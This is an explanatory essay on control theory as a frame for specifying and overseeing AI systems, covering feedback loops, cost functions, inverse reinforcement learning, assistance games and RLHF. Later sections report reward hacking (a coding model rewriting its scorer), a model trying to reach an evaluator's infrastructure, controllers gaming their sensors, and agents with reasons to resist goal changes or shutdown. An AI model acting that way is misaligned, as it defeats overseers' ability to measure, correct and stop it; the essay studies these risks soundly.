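# Control theory as a way to specify what AI systems should achieve, and its limits for oversight by a society

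## The feedback loop and its application to AI

Control theory is the branch of applied mathematics that studies how to bring a changing system to a desired condition and keep it there. It began formally in 1868, when James Clerk Maxwell analysed the spinning governors that kept engines at a steady speed. Engineers now use it in autopilots, power grids, chemical plants and robots. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence, partly to make AI systems behave as specified and partly to study whether the people responsible for those systems can correct them in time.

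The *controlled system*, which engineers call the plant, is the thing whose behaviour somebody wants to govern. Its *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines its future behaviour. A *controller* determines the corrections, and may be a circuit, a program, a person or an institution. It measures the system through a *sensor* and acts on it through an *actuator* to bring it towards a *target value*. The *error* is the difference between the target and the measurement. A *disturbance* is any other influence on the system, such as wind on an aircraft.

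A controller that follows a plan fixed in advance runs in *open loop*. For example, a boiler on a timer burns for the same two hours whether the house is warm or freezing. A thermostat runs in *closed loop*, or with *feedback*, because it bases each correction on the measured effect of earlier ones.

### A heated room

Let T(t) be the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than the outdoors in hour t. Each hour the room keeps 90% of that warmth, and the heater adds an amount u(t):

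T(t+1) = 0.9T(t) + u(t)

The target is 20 degrees. At that temperature the room loses 2 degrees an hour, so an open-loop plan would supply exactly 2 degrees an hour. The plan works as long as the room keeps 90% of its temperature each hour. If someone leaves a window open and the room keeps only 80%, the same plan lets it settle at 10 degrees.

The simplest feedback rule heats in proportion to the error: u = k(20 − T), where the number k is the *gain*. With k = 0.4 and a cold start, the temperature runs 8, 12, 14, 15, halving its distance from a final level of 16 each hour. It never reaches 20, because a heater that responds only to error needs some error to keep running. At 16 the error is 4, so the heater supplies 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 degrees, which is exactly what the room loses in an hour. With the window open, the room settles at 13.3, which is less than three degrees lower. Under the fixed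 plan it fell by ten.

Raising the gain, k, reduces the shortfall, because the room settles at 20k/(k + 0.1), which approaches 20 as k grows. The gain also determines how the room approaches its settling temperature, since the remaining distance is multiplied by 0.9 − k each hour.

| Gain k | Final level | Hourly multiplier | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 | 0.5 | smooth approach |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0 | arrives in one step |
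| 1.8 | 18.9 | −0.9 | swings above and below, slowly calming |
| 2.0 | none | −1.1 | swings ever more widely |

At k = 2 a cold room goes to 40, then −4, then 44.4, then −8.8 (the formula lets the heater cool as well as heat). A loop is *stable* if deviations stay bounded or die out instead of growing, and this one becomes unstable once k passes 1.9. Even at k = 1.9 the formula gives a final level of 19, so no gain that keeps the room stable will close the gap to the target.

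A second term that accumulates past error, which engineers call *integral action*, removes the remaining error. If S is the sum of all earlier errors, the rule becomes u = 0.4(20 − T) + 0.1S. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so the temperature can settle only at 20, whether the window is open or shut. The added term also causes some overshoot. From a cold start with the window shut, the temperature peaks at about 23 before it settles. An engineer could instead calculate a fixed correction from a model of the room, but any mistake in the model can then leave a persistent error, according to *Integral Feedback*, a page of MIT course notes.

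Most industrial control is only slightly more elaborate than this. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) quotes a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID feedback, which combines a proportional term, an integral term, and a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing. Such a controller requires very little information about the system it controls. The one in the example corrects for the open window without any information about windows. Setting it up does require some knowledge, though, since somebody had to find out that a gain of 2 was too much.

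Before choosing a gain, a designer also checks two properties of the system. The system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any starting state to any desired one, and *observable* if its state can be worked out from the inputs and the available measurements.

### Cybernetics and Wiener's warning

The study of control and the study of machine intelligence were once nearly the same subject. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named it cybernetics in 1948, after the Greek word for a steersman, and put feedback at its centre. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace the history the two fields share. Wiener invited Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had published a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943, to work with him. Artificial intelligence became a separate discipline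 at Dartmouth in 1956, but ideas continued to pass between the two fields. In the 1960s engineers used the term "reinforcement learning" for systems that adapt their behaviour in response to feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, credit the first formulation of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to a 1960 paper on optimal control.

That same year, Wiener (1960) asked what would happen when the controller was a machine that learns. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* argued against the common reassurance that a machine produces only what its makers put into it, so they can always step in and change its course. The counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training.

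One danger Wiener saw was that a machine may pursue the purpose its makers gave it rather than the one they meant. He imagined a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

The other danger was speed, and Wiener's argument about it comes from control theory. He wrote that human action is itself a feedback action, so people need information before they can correct anything. He compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. An off switch does not help someone who learns too late that they should have used it. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt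 on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The demand for an exactly right goal therefore applies to machines that nobody can correct in time. A slightly wrong setting on a thermostat is only a nuisance, because whoever feels cold can change it.

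### Three ways to draw the loop

Researchers draw the feedback loop around AI in three places, so the same model can be the controller in one loop and the controlled system in another.

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI is the controller. A robot's software reads camera images and moves an arm; a coding agent reads error messages and edits files. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agents with memory, learning and tools in these terms. An agent is harder to analyze this way than a thermostat because it may retune itself, switch between controllers or revise its objective while the loop is running. The paper does not establish when a loop stays stable through such changes and leaves that to future work.

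The AI can also be the controlled system, with a developer, a user or a monitoring program as the controller. In the fullest recent account, Amo Alonso and Pavone split a generative model into four nested processes, each with its own state: the mixing of information between tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text), the passage of internal activity through the network's layers, the gradual building of an output, and the exchange of outputs and replies with the outside world. Training forms a slower loop around all four, and its state is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nosrati and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well with a second network fitted to human judgements, as such a loop. The model is the system, the human judgements are the feedback signal and the learning algorithm is the controller.

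Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) assign the parts differently in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*. They treat the contents of the network's layers as the state and the weights as the control input, which turns training into the design of an *open-loop* controller. The two descriptions are compatible, because the weights respond to feedback during training but afterwards act like the boiler's timer, following a plan that no measurement changes. This is why Amo Alonso and Pavone think retraining is not enough by itself. No training run can cover every user, task and setting that a model will meet, so reliable behaviour also requires something that monitors and corrects the model while it runs.

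In the widest loop, the controlled system is a whole society, including its AI systems, and the controllers are, loosely speaking, companies, regulators and voters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out conditions for being "in control" in such a setting, including a working control loop, enough distinct responses to offset the disturbances that arise (requisite variety), and subordinate parts whose own goals serve the goals of the whole. The paper also distinguishes being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal. This distinction hardly matters for a room with a set temperature, but it matters a great deal for a population that reacts to its regulators and disagrees about what the goal should be.

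"Control" and "controllability" also have other meanings in AI safety. "AI control" is a research programme, associated with Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues since 2023, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model is deliberately working against its developers. It shares an aim with control theory but little of the mathematics. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI safety requires more than alignment, uses "controllability" to mean how readily a deployed system yields when someone with authority halts, overrides or redirects it. A model could obey every such command and still be uncontrollable in the engineer's sense if no available input would bring it to the behaviour its user wants.

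### Perrier's case for control theory in alignment

The position paper *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier sees two gaps in existing work. Much alignment research consists of observations about specific models, with few guarantees that they apply to others. Researchers also have no agreed account of where in an AI system each safeguard acts or how one safeguard affects another.

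Perrier's map is the Alignment Control Stack. It has ten layers, each with things to measure and things to adjust, of which these are examples:

| Layer | Measure | Adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | temperature, power use | processor speed, scheduling |
| 2. System software | memory and processor load | quotas, isolation of programs |
| 3. AI framework | size of training gradients | caps on gradient size |
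| 4. Model architecture | parameter count, computing cost | network design, pruning |
| 5. Training process | learning curves | data, objective, learning rate |
| 6. Behavioural output | accuracy, toxicity scores | output filters, referral to a person |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | faithfulness of explanations | edits to internal components |
| 8. Preference and reward | human ratings of outputs | reward models, written principles |
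| 9. Multi-agent and social | rates of cooperation | incentives, communication rules |
| 10. Societal impact | employment, inequality, incidents | laws, standards, audits |

The stack is useful because it requires anyone proposing a safeguard to name the sensor and the actuator. It also draws attention to faults that cross layers. A badly built data pipeline at layer 5 can undermine a good output filter at layer 6, and a harm that appears at layer 10 may need new training data at layer 5. However, some layers are less ready for control theory than others. Physics supplies the equations for a chip's temperature, but nobody has a comparable equation linking a statute to inequality. Perrier concedes part of this, noting that the upper layers have to draw on the economics of incentives and social choice theory, and that the controls at layer 10 are mostly human institutions.

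To show how the mathematics could connect two layers, Perrier offers a toy model of training (layer 5) and behaviour (layer 6):

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the update that training applies, and y is a score for behaviour, such as toxicity. The list c, the "read-out", gives each weight's contribution to the score. Both noise terms are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve). One controller moves the weights towards a target list w*, and a cost function penalises both the remaining distance and large updates. Because the weights are hidden at this stage, a Kalman filter estimates them from y. This is the standard method for inferring a hidden state from noisy measurements. A second controller makes small corrections to the output to keep the score near its own target. For systems of this kind, a classical result called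 the separation principle guarantees that the best estimator and the best controller, designed separately, also form the best combination. Perrier concludes that the two layers together provably minimise the expected cost.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that real models do not meet. The dynamics of a large network are not linear, and Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the passage through its layers as so high-dimensional and strongly nonlinear that none of the tools for linear systems apply. The read-out c is also unknown. To detect a feature such as toxicity in the network's internal activity, someone has to fit a sensor to labelled examples. Assuming a known target list w* skips even more of the problem, since anyone who knew the right weights could simply install them.

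The toy model also fails the observability test from the heated room example. Every score measures the same weighted sum of the weights, plus noise. Two sets of weights with the same sum will produce the same scores, apart from noise, however long anyone watches, so the filter cannot distinguish them. With more than one weight, the equation for the steady-state filter has no solution, except in special cases where the noise moves the weights along a single direction. The loop could still usefully hold the score near its target, but it could not bring the weights to w*.

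Perrier calls this example a toy, so it would be unfair to judge the whole proposal by it. Engineers often use linear approximations for nonlinear machines, and these work well near a chosen operating point, but training moves a network far from where it started. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) are sympathetic to the general project but warn against transferring control theory's methods directly to AI. Control engineers built their safety methods for systems with explicit equations, whereas a neural network's behaviour is implicit in what it learned from data. Ullrich and colleagues propose "data control", which starts by redefining stability and robustness for learned systems.

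Perrier answers four objections, including that models with billions of parameters are too complex to analyse or would take too much computation to control. He replies that stochastic and robust control are designed to handle uncertainty, and that practical methods find approximate solutions. The PID survey broadly supports this, since thousands of industrial loops work without a full model of the plant, but it does not show that the more powerful methods scale. Amo Alonso and Pavone reported in November 2026 that nobody had yet systematically applied learned value functions or model-predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead and then replans, to a system with billions of parameters.

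Other critics would rather study a model's internal mechanisms directly. Perrier regards that work as complementary and assigns it layer 7, which seems right, because finding out what a network represents is one way to build a sensor. Some practitioners prefer to experiment, collect feedback and deploy gradually. Perrier answers that they still need principled rules for when and how to adapt. This claim is modest and hard to reject, but it is far from enough to make control theory central.

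The remaining objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A formal controller needs a formal objective, and people have trouble writing down their values without leaving loopholes. Perrier replies that every method based on optimisation shares this problem, and that minimax and game-theoretic techniques, which plan for the worst case or for an adversary, can account for attempts to exploit the objective. But someone still has to specify what counts as a bad outcome. These techniques protect a loop against disturbances and modelling errors within stated bounds, but they cannot detect that the target is wrong. In the heated room, if the dial is set to 30 when it should be set to 20, integral action will bring the temperature to 30.

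## Stating a goal: target values, cost functions and open-ended objectives

The goal for the heated room was one number on a dial, but the choice of gain also reflected a judgement about how much heat was worth using to get warm. Control engineers usually prefer to write that judgement down. They call a goal statement complete when it names a quantity that a sensor can measure and gives either a target for it or a cost function that scores every deviation. It must also set a time horizon, the period over which deviations count, and include a penalty for acting, because acting usually uses fuel and causes wear.

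The vague goal "Keep the room comfortable" can be made precise by adding a measurement, a target value, a time period and a trade-off between temperature error and fuel use: "Keep the thermometer near 20 degrees for the next 24 hours, and treat an hour spent one degree off as equivalent to burning one extra unit of fuel."

### The linear-quadratic regulator

The standard method for turning such a statement into a controller is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR. In the simplest case, x(t) is the deviation from the target at step t, and it stays as it is unless the controller acts:

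x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The cost of each step is q·x² + r·u², where x is the deviation, u is the input, and q and r are positive weights. Because the terms are squared, one deviation of 4 adds as much to the total cost as sixteen deviations of 1. There is a trade-off between the two terms, described in the Stanford lecture slides on the regulator, because a large input removes the deviation quickly but adds a large cost of its own.

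The controller has to minimise the total cost over an unlimited horizon. Suppose that the lowest possible total from a deviation x is p·x², for some number p. An action u then costs r·u² now and p·(x + u)² later. The sum is smallest when r·u + p·(x + u) = 0, which gives

u = −K·x, where K = p/(r + p)

The controller therefore removes the same fraction K of the deviation at every step. To find p, set the total cost equal to the cost of this step plus the cost of everything after it: p = q + r·K² + p·(1 − K)². This simplifies to p² = q·p + q·r, and the positive solution is

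p = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

With q = r = 1, p is 1.618 and K is 0.618.

| Price of deviation q | Price of acting r | Removed each step | Left after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 6% |
| 1 | 10 | 27% | 39% |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 62% | 6% |

The best K also depends on the horizon, so two controllers with the same q and r can behave quite differently if one has a deadline. If only one step remains, and the deviation left at the end is still penalized by q·x², the best K is q/(r + q). With r = 10 that is 9% instead of 27%, because the benefit of a correction no longer has time to build up.

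### What behaviour reveals about a goal

The last row of the table matches the second because multiplying both weights by five changes the total cost but not the best action. Nobody watching the controller could therefore tell (1,1) from (5,5). Working backwards from an observed K gives q/r = K²/(1 − K), which determines only the ratio of the weights.

This ambiguity matters when somebody uses the observed behaviour to decide what to do in a new situation. Imagine two neighbours who each use buckets to keep a garden pond near its ideal level, and who each correct 27% of any deviation per day. One cares a great deal about the level (q = 1) but finds the work hard because of a bad back (r = 10). The other doesn't care much about it (q = 0.1) and finds the work easy (r = 1). Now both buy pumps, with a running cost of r = 1. The first neighbour's pump should remove 62% of the deviation each day,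 while the second's should still remove 27%. An installer could not have worked out these settings by watching the neighbours use buckets, because both behaved the same way.

In the 1960s, control theorists studied the inverse problem of finding the criteria for which a given policy is optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963) solved some simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. A year later, Kalman gave a full analysis for linear systems with one input and quadratic costs. His main theorem is that a stable control law is optimal for some such cost exactly when its "return difference" has a magnitude of at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means the feedback never amplifies the effect of variations in the system's components.

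Some stable controllers fail the equivalent test in the one-variable example. A controller with K = 1.5 overshoots, turning a deviation of 8 into −4, then 2, then −1. It still reaches the target, but the formula for q/r gives −4.5, so no positive values of q and r make its behaviour optimal. An observer may therefore find many cost functions that explain a controller's behaviour, or none. With several variables, the cost functions that fit can differ by more than scale. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) describes recovering the state costs from optimal trajectories as ill-posed in general.

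AI researchers call the same problem *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring the reward function an agent is maximising from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and found that the set is large. It always includes a reward that is the same whatever the agent does, because every policy is optimal under such a reward, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This tie-breaker is sensible, but the observer chooses it, so it isn't evidence about which reward the agent is maximising.

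Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer can recover an agent's reward up to a constant by watching the agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates for future rewards. The pumps provide different environments for the neighbours, who behave differently from each other once acting becomes easier or harder. But the proof assumes that agents' choices are partly random in a specified way, which may not be true of people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the relation between human preferences and behaviour as practically impossible to capture in a simple model, and works out how wrong a model can be before the inferences fail.

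They fail badly in the pond example. An observer who does not know about the bad back and assumes r = 1 will conclude that the first neighbour's q is 0.1, a tenth of its true value. More observations with buckets would only make the observer more confident in the wrong value.

### Goals that can be met

Under the regulator, effort is proportional to the deviation, and it stops when the deviation is zero. An *open-ended objective* has no such point. Suppose the cost of deviation is replaced by a reward of 1 per step for every unit of x, with the price of acting unchanged. A unit gained now pays 1 in each of the n steps that remain, so it is worth n in total, and the best effort is

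u = n/(2r)

The formula no longer contains x, so an agent that already has a million units works as hard as one that has none. A longer horizon makes both work harder. With r = 1 and a hundred steps to go, the best effort is 50.

The best-known example of an open-ended objective is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's older view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. Living things do this with temperature, water and food, and biologists call it *homeostasis*.

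Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should have a separate target for each objective, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the target in either direction. For example, an animal might need 10 units of food and 10 of water. If its score is the sum of the two, 20 units of food and no water is as good as 10 of each. With squared distances, the first diet has a penalty of 200 and the second has none. Pihlakas expects an agent built this way to go idle once its targets are met, and to have little reason to resist when people change the targets or switch it off.

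The claim about idleness follows from the mathematics, at least for an agent that knows how far it is from its targets, but the claim about shutdown needs a further assumption. A thermostat has no representation of its dial, so it does not resist changes to it. An agent that plans ahead and scores the future by its present targets would have a reason to stop people changing them. Pihlakas deals with this by having the agent assume that its targets may change, but then the agent accepts changes because of that assumption rather than because it is homeostatic. The post lists changing targets among the problems whose details remain unsolved.

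The main objection to the whole approach is that an agent that can't be certain it has met its target may keep acting to raise the probability that it has. Suppose an AI has the goal of putting exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, has counted them, and calculates a 99.99% probability of success. More cameras, a recount or a fortress around the bin might raise that to 99.9999%. If the agent maximises the probability of success, each of these steps is worth taking unless its objective penalises the effort too heavily. Such a penalty is a weak safeguard, because the agent could write a copy of itself without the penalty and let the copy do the work.

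Squared costs have the same loophole. The expected squared deviation equals the square of the average deviation plus the variance, so an agent whose count is right on average can still lower its expected cost by reducing its uncertainty. The ordinary regulator never does this. If random disturbances strike the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the best K stays the same, because none of the available inputs can make the disturbances smaller. If the controller had an input that could, the same cost function would make that input worth using, so a thermostat behaves well largely because it can do only one thing.

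A bounded goal still has an advantage here. The agent in the example can gain at most one ten-thousandth of the value of success by going to extremes, so even a modest penalty on the resources it uses would stop it. With an open-ended objective, the possible gain has no limit and may exceed any fixed penalty. Giving the agent several targets can create that penalty, since building a fortress uses up things that other objectives need. However, somebody has to include the right other objectives, and squaring creates another problem. Pihlakas notes that the agent would give all its attention to a target it cannot reach, because that target is always the furthest from being met.

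### Tests on language models

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models tend to maximise, which one might not expect of systems that learn mainly by predicting text. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played each of four text-only games ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

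In the simplest homeostatic game, the model chose how much to consume to keep one internal level near a target, while random changes of between −5 and +3 shifted the level. Deviations of up to 10 carried no penalty. Beyond that, the model lost ten points per unit of deviation. Both models mostly succeeded.

The next game had two such levels, independent of each other, and both models showed runaway behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their target of 100 for about forty steps, then began adding to the second whether or not it needed more, and that level finished 227 above the target. In another run, it added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions until it was adding 325 at a time. The level ended 10,978 above the target. Under the game's rules, the model earned 325 points for consumption in a step near the end and lost about 110,000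 for excess.

Another game had open-ended objectives with diminishing returns. The model divided up to ten units per step between two totals, which began at 110 and 120, and lost points for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started sensibly but gave everything to the first total from step 11 onward. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Under the scoring formula, the last step earned just under one point for the harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. Adding a sentence to the instructions that said balance was beneficial improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

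The faults were milder in the fourth game, which involved harvesting a crop that regrows. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much to get the best long-term yield, while GPT-4o mini let the crop reach its maximum and then harvested too little, often cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these patterns may reflect a default towards maximising a single objective. They also offer a less alarming explanation, that the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier replies. The accelerating run fits this second explanation well, because a text predictor would readily extend the sequence 15, 20, 25. If so, each correction would depend on the previous correction instead of the error, and the control loop would no longer respond to the level. Running the games without the message history would help to separate the two explanations, since the models need only the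 current readings to play well.

It is also unclear how often these failures occur. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) prints excerpts from failed runs but gives no overall rates, arguing that averages would hide the fact that runs fail at different steps and on different objectives. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but the paper could also have counted the failures without hiding those differences. It adds that some runs succeeded to the end and that models that went wrong usually did not recover. Both models date from 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones, so the results are better evidence that a model can understand a bounded goal and still fail to pursue it than of how current systems behave.

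### Target-seeking or maximising?

Some people think target-seeking also describes existing agents, including humans, better than maximising does. William Powers proposed this in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the founding text of *perceptual control theory*. In this theory, organisms act to keep their perceptions at reference values through a hierarchy of controllers, in which higher ones set the reference values for lower ones. *Book Review* (2017), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, finds Powers most convincing about the lowest levels. Sensors in the tendons signal muscle tension, and the spinal cord calculates the correction. The reviewer considers this mainstream science but is less certain how widely accepted Powers's next levels are, which control direction and then position.

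Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have debated whether the control-theory picture of an agent should replace the usual one, in which an agent assigns a number (utility) to every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Supporters of the control picture argued that controllers are more robust because they need only an error signal, whereas a utility maximiser may behave erratically if it discovers that some term in its utility function is not well defined. They also hoped that an agent that reacts to one noticed problem at a time would avoid the puzzles that arise from adding up unlimited amounts of good and bad.

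Their main difficulty was risk. Suppose one option would probably save many lives but might kill a few people, and another is safer but would save fewer. A utility maximiser has a procedure for choosing between them. A controller would need to measure how far each option's distribution of outcomes is from the desired distribution, and that measure would amount to a utility function. Another participant observed that the two kinds of system can imitate each other well, so arguments for either tend to be about which is more intuitive or compact.

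For the regulator, the rule "remove 62% of the error" and the instruction "minimise the sum of x² + u²" produce the same behaviour in the system they were designed for, but different behaviour when that system changes. Suppose each unit of effort suddenly moves x four times as far. The fixed rule now turns a deviation of 1 into −1.47, then 2.17, and becomes unstable. An agent that minimises the cost, and has detected the change, recalculates and removes 94% of the deviation per step. An observer can therefore test which kind of agent they are dealing with by changing its circumstances and seeing whether it finds a new way to the same end. This ability to adapt makes an optimiser more useful than a fixed rule, but it also makes a mistake in its objective matter more.

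### Russell's criticism of the fixed objective

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell criticises the practice of supplying an objective for machinery to optimise, whether that objective is a target or open-ended. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise losses, economists maximise utility or profit, and AI researchers maximise rewards. Russell calls this approach the standard model and considers it unworkable outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would also have reason to acquire resources and prevent interference. Russell's present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. If its objective is to maximise clicks, it can learn to make users more predictable instead of serving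 their preferences.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise the worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare two robots. One has an untrained network for a controller, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen reward function, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also gives valuable results.

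The definition requires only that the score depend on outcomes, so it includes bounded objectives, and the argument still applies to homeostatic goals. How far the theorem applies to real systems depends on its conditions. Marklund and colleagues consider situations in which the great majority of possible outcomes are nearly worthless to the designer, and the agent knows its environment well enough to find whichever outcome scores highest. Someone who thinks that approximately right objectives usually lead to approximately right outcomes would dispute the first condition.

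Russell's alternative is a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what they are and treats human behaviour as the ultimate evidence. The formal version is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share one payoff. In the basic game, only the person knows the payoff. The robot starts with a probability for each possible payoff (its *prior*) and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person may behave differently because the robot is there, for example by teaching it.

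Such a robot might let people switch it off because waiting for their decision can have a higher expected value than acting at once. Suppose it is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If it waits, and the owner allows the action only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is better because the owner knows something the robot does not, so a robot that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting.

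The argument weakens when people make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by waiting only if e is below 40%. For a robot that is 95% sure the action is good, the limit is 5%. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only if the owner is wrong less often than the robot expects its own judgment to be. The robot therefore defers less as it learns, which is fine if its confidence is justified but dangerous otherwise.

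The proposal mostly shifts the specification problem from writing down the right objective to choosing a prior that includes it. Russell notes that the robot is guaranteed to have non-negative value to people only under certain assumptions about the prior. Designers also need a model of how preferences produce behaviour, and the example of the neighbour with the bad back shows how such a model can be wrong. A robot that misjudged how hard the work was for its owner would become steadily more certain that the owner did not care about the pond, and would therefore have less reason to ask.

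Using a prior over possible objectives still helps, because observing human behaviour can reduce errors in the prior but not in a fixed cost function. In effect, assistance games put the goal itself inside a feedback loop, with human behaviour as the measurement. This works provided the prior gives the true objective some probability and the model of behaviour is roughly right. Russell is explicit that it also depends on a continuing flow of information. If no further evidence about the objective can arrive, the machine averages over its uncertainty and acts as though it had a fixed objective.

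Russell leaves open how to decide for people whose preferences change, how to keep a machine from changing those preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. The difference between (1,1) and (5,5) matters again for the last question. Two neighbours with those costs would look after their separate ponds in the same way. If they had to share one pump, a machine minimising their combined cost would favour the neighbour with (5,5), but it couldn't work out which neighbour that was from watching them tend their own ponds.

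## Measuring whether the goal is met

A controller relies on a measurement of whether its goal is met, however carefully the goal is stated. A thermostat set to 20 degrees responds only to the reading on its thermometer, even if the air in the room is at a different temperature.

Suppose the thermometer in the heated room reads 3 degrees too high. A controller with integral action keeps correcting until the reading reaches the target of 20, which happens when the room is at 17. A stronger controller, if it is stable, only gets the room to 17 sooner.

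The loop shows no sign of the fault, because the measured error is zero. Someone who knows the room well might notice that the heater is using too little fuel. Holding the room at 20 takes 2 degrees of heat an hour, and this heater supplies 1.7. But a slightly better insulated room, one that keeps 91.5% of its warmth each hour, would also need 1.7 to stay at 20. The owner could distinguish the two cases by leaving the heater off for a few days, until the room is as cold as the outdoors. A sound thermometer would then read 0 on the scale used here, and the faulty one would read 3. This test works only because the owner knows the true temperature at that point from another source.

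### When the controller can influence its sensor

Once somebody has found a constant error of 3, they can easily fix it by turning the dial to 23. An error that the controller itself can change is much harder to deal with.

Suppose a heater uses 1 unit of fuel to warm a room by one degree, and a lamp beside the thermometer uses a quarter of a unit to raise the reading by one degree without warming the room. Bringing the reading from 0 to 20 takes 20 units with the heater and 5 with the lamp, so a controller that minimises fuel use will use only the lamp, and the room will stay cold. If the fuel each device used grew with the square of the degrees it added, as cost does in the linear-quadratic regulator, the controller would use the least fuel by warming the room by 4 degrees and raising the reading by the other 16 with the lamp.

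Goodhart's law applies to the measurements in a control loop. Each reading is the true quantity plus an error. While nobody is trying to raise the reading, the error is small and haphazard, so the reading is good evidence about the true quantity. A controller that works to raise the reading will increase whichever part is easier to increase. The earlier correlation between the reading and the true quantity was real, but it held in a system where nobody was trying to raise the reading.

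AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without doing the task better. Whether this happens depends on how hard it is to improve at the task compared with finding a shortcut. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe an experiment in which a model learned to write code and could rewrite the program that scored its work. Its early attempts to do so failed, so it went back to solving the problems. It returned to hacking once further improvement had become harder to achieve than a working shortcut. An evaluator who looked only at the middle of the run would have missed the hacking.

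When a system cannot meet a goal legitimately, it may try to influence the measurement instead. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a hacking test that had no solution because its staff had misconfigured it. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

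### RLHF as a feedback loop

In RLHF, the sensor is the *reward model*, a network fitted to human judgements, usually comparisons between answers. The actuator is the weight update, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. This actuator is crude because, as Amo Alonso and Pavone explain, the training algorithm assigns credit to the whole answer at once, using a single score for every word in it.

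The reward is also an open-ended objective, since no score is high enough to stop at. What holds the model back is a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. For a given prompt, training maximises the average over the model's answers y of

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes an answer ten times more likely, its score falls by 2.3β. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

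Early work on the method used a textbook controller to choose β. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues picked a target for the KL divergence and adjusted the penalty as training went on:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

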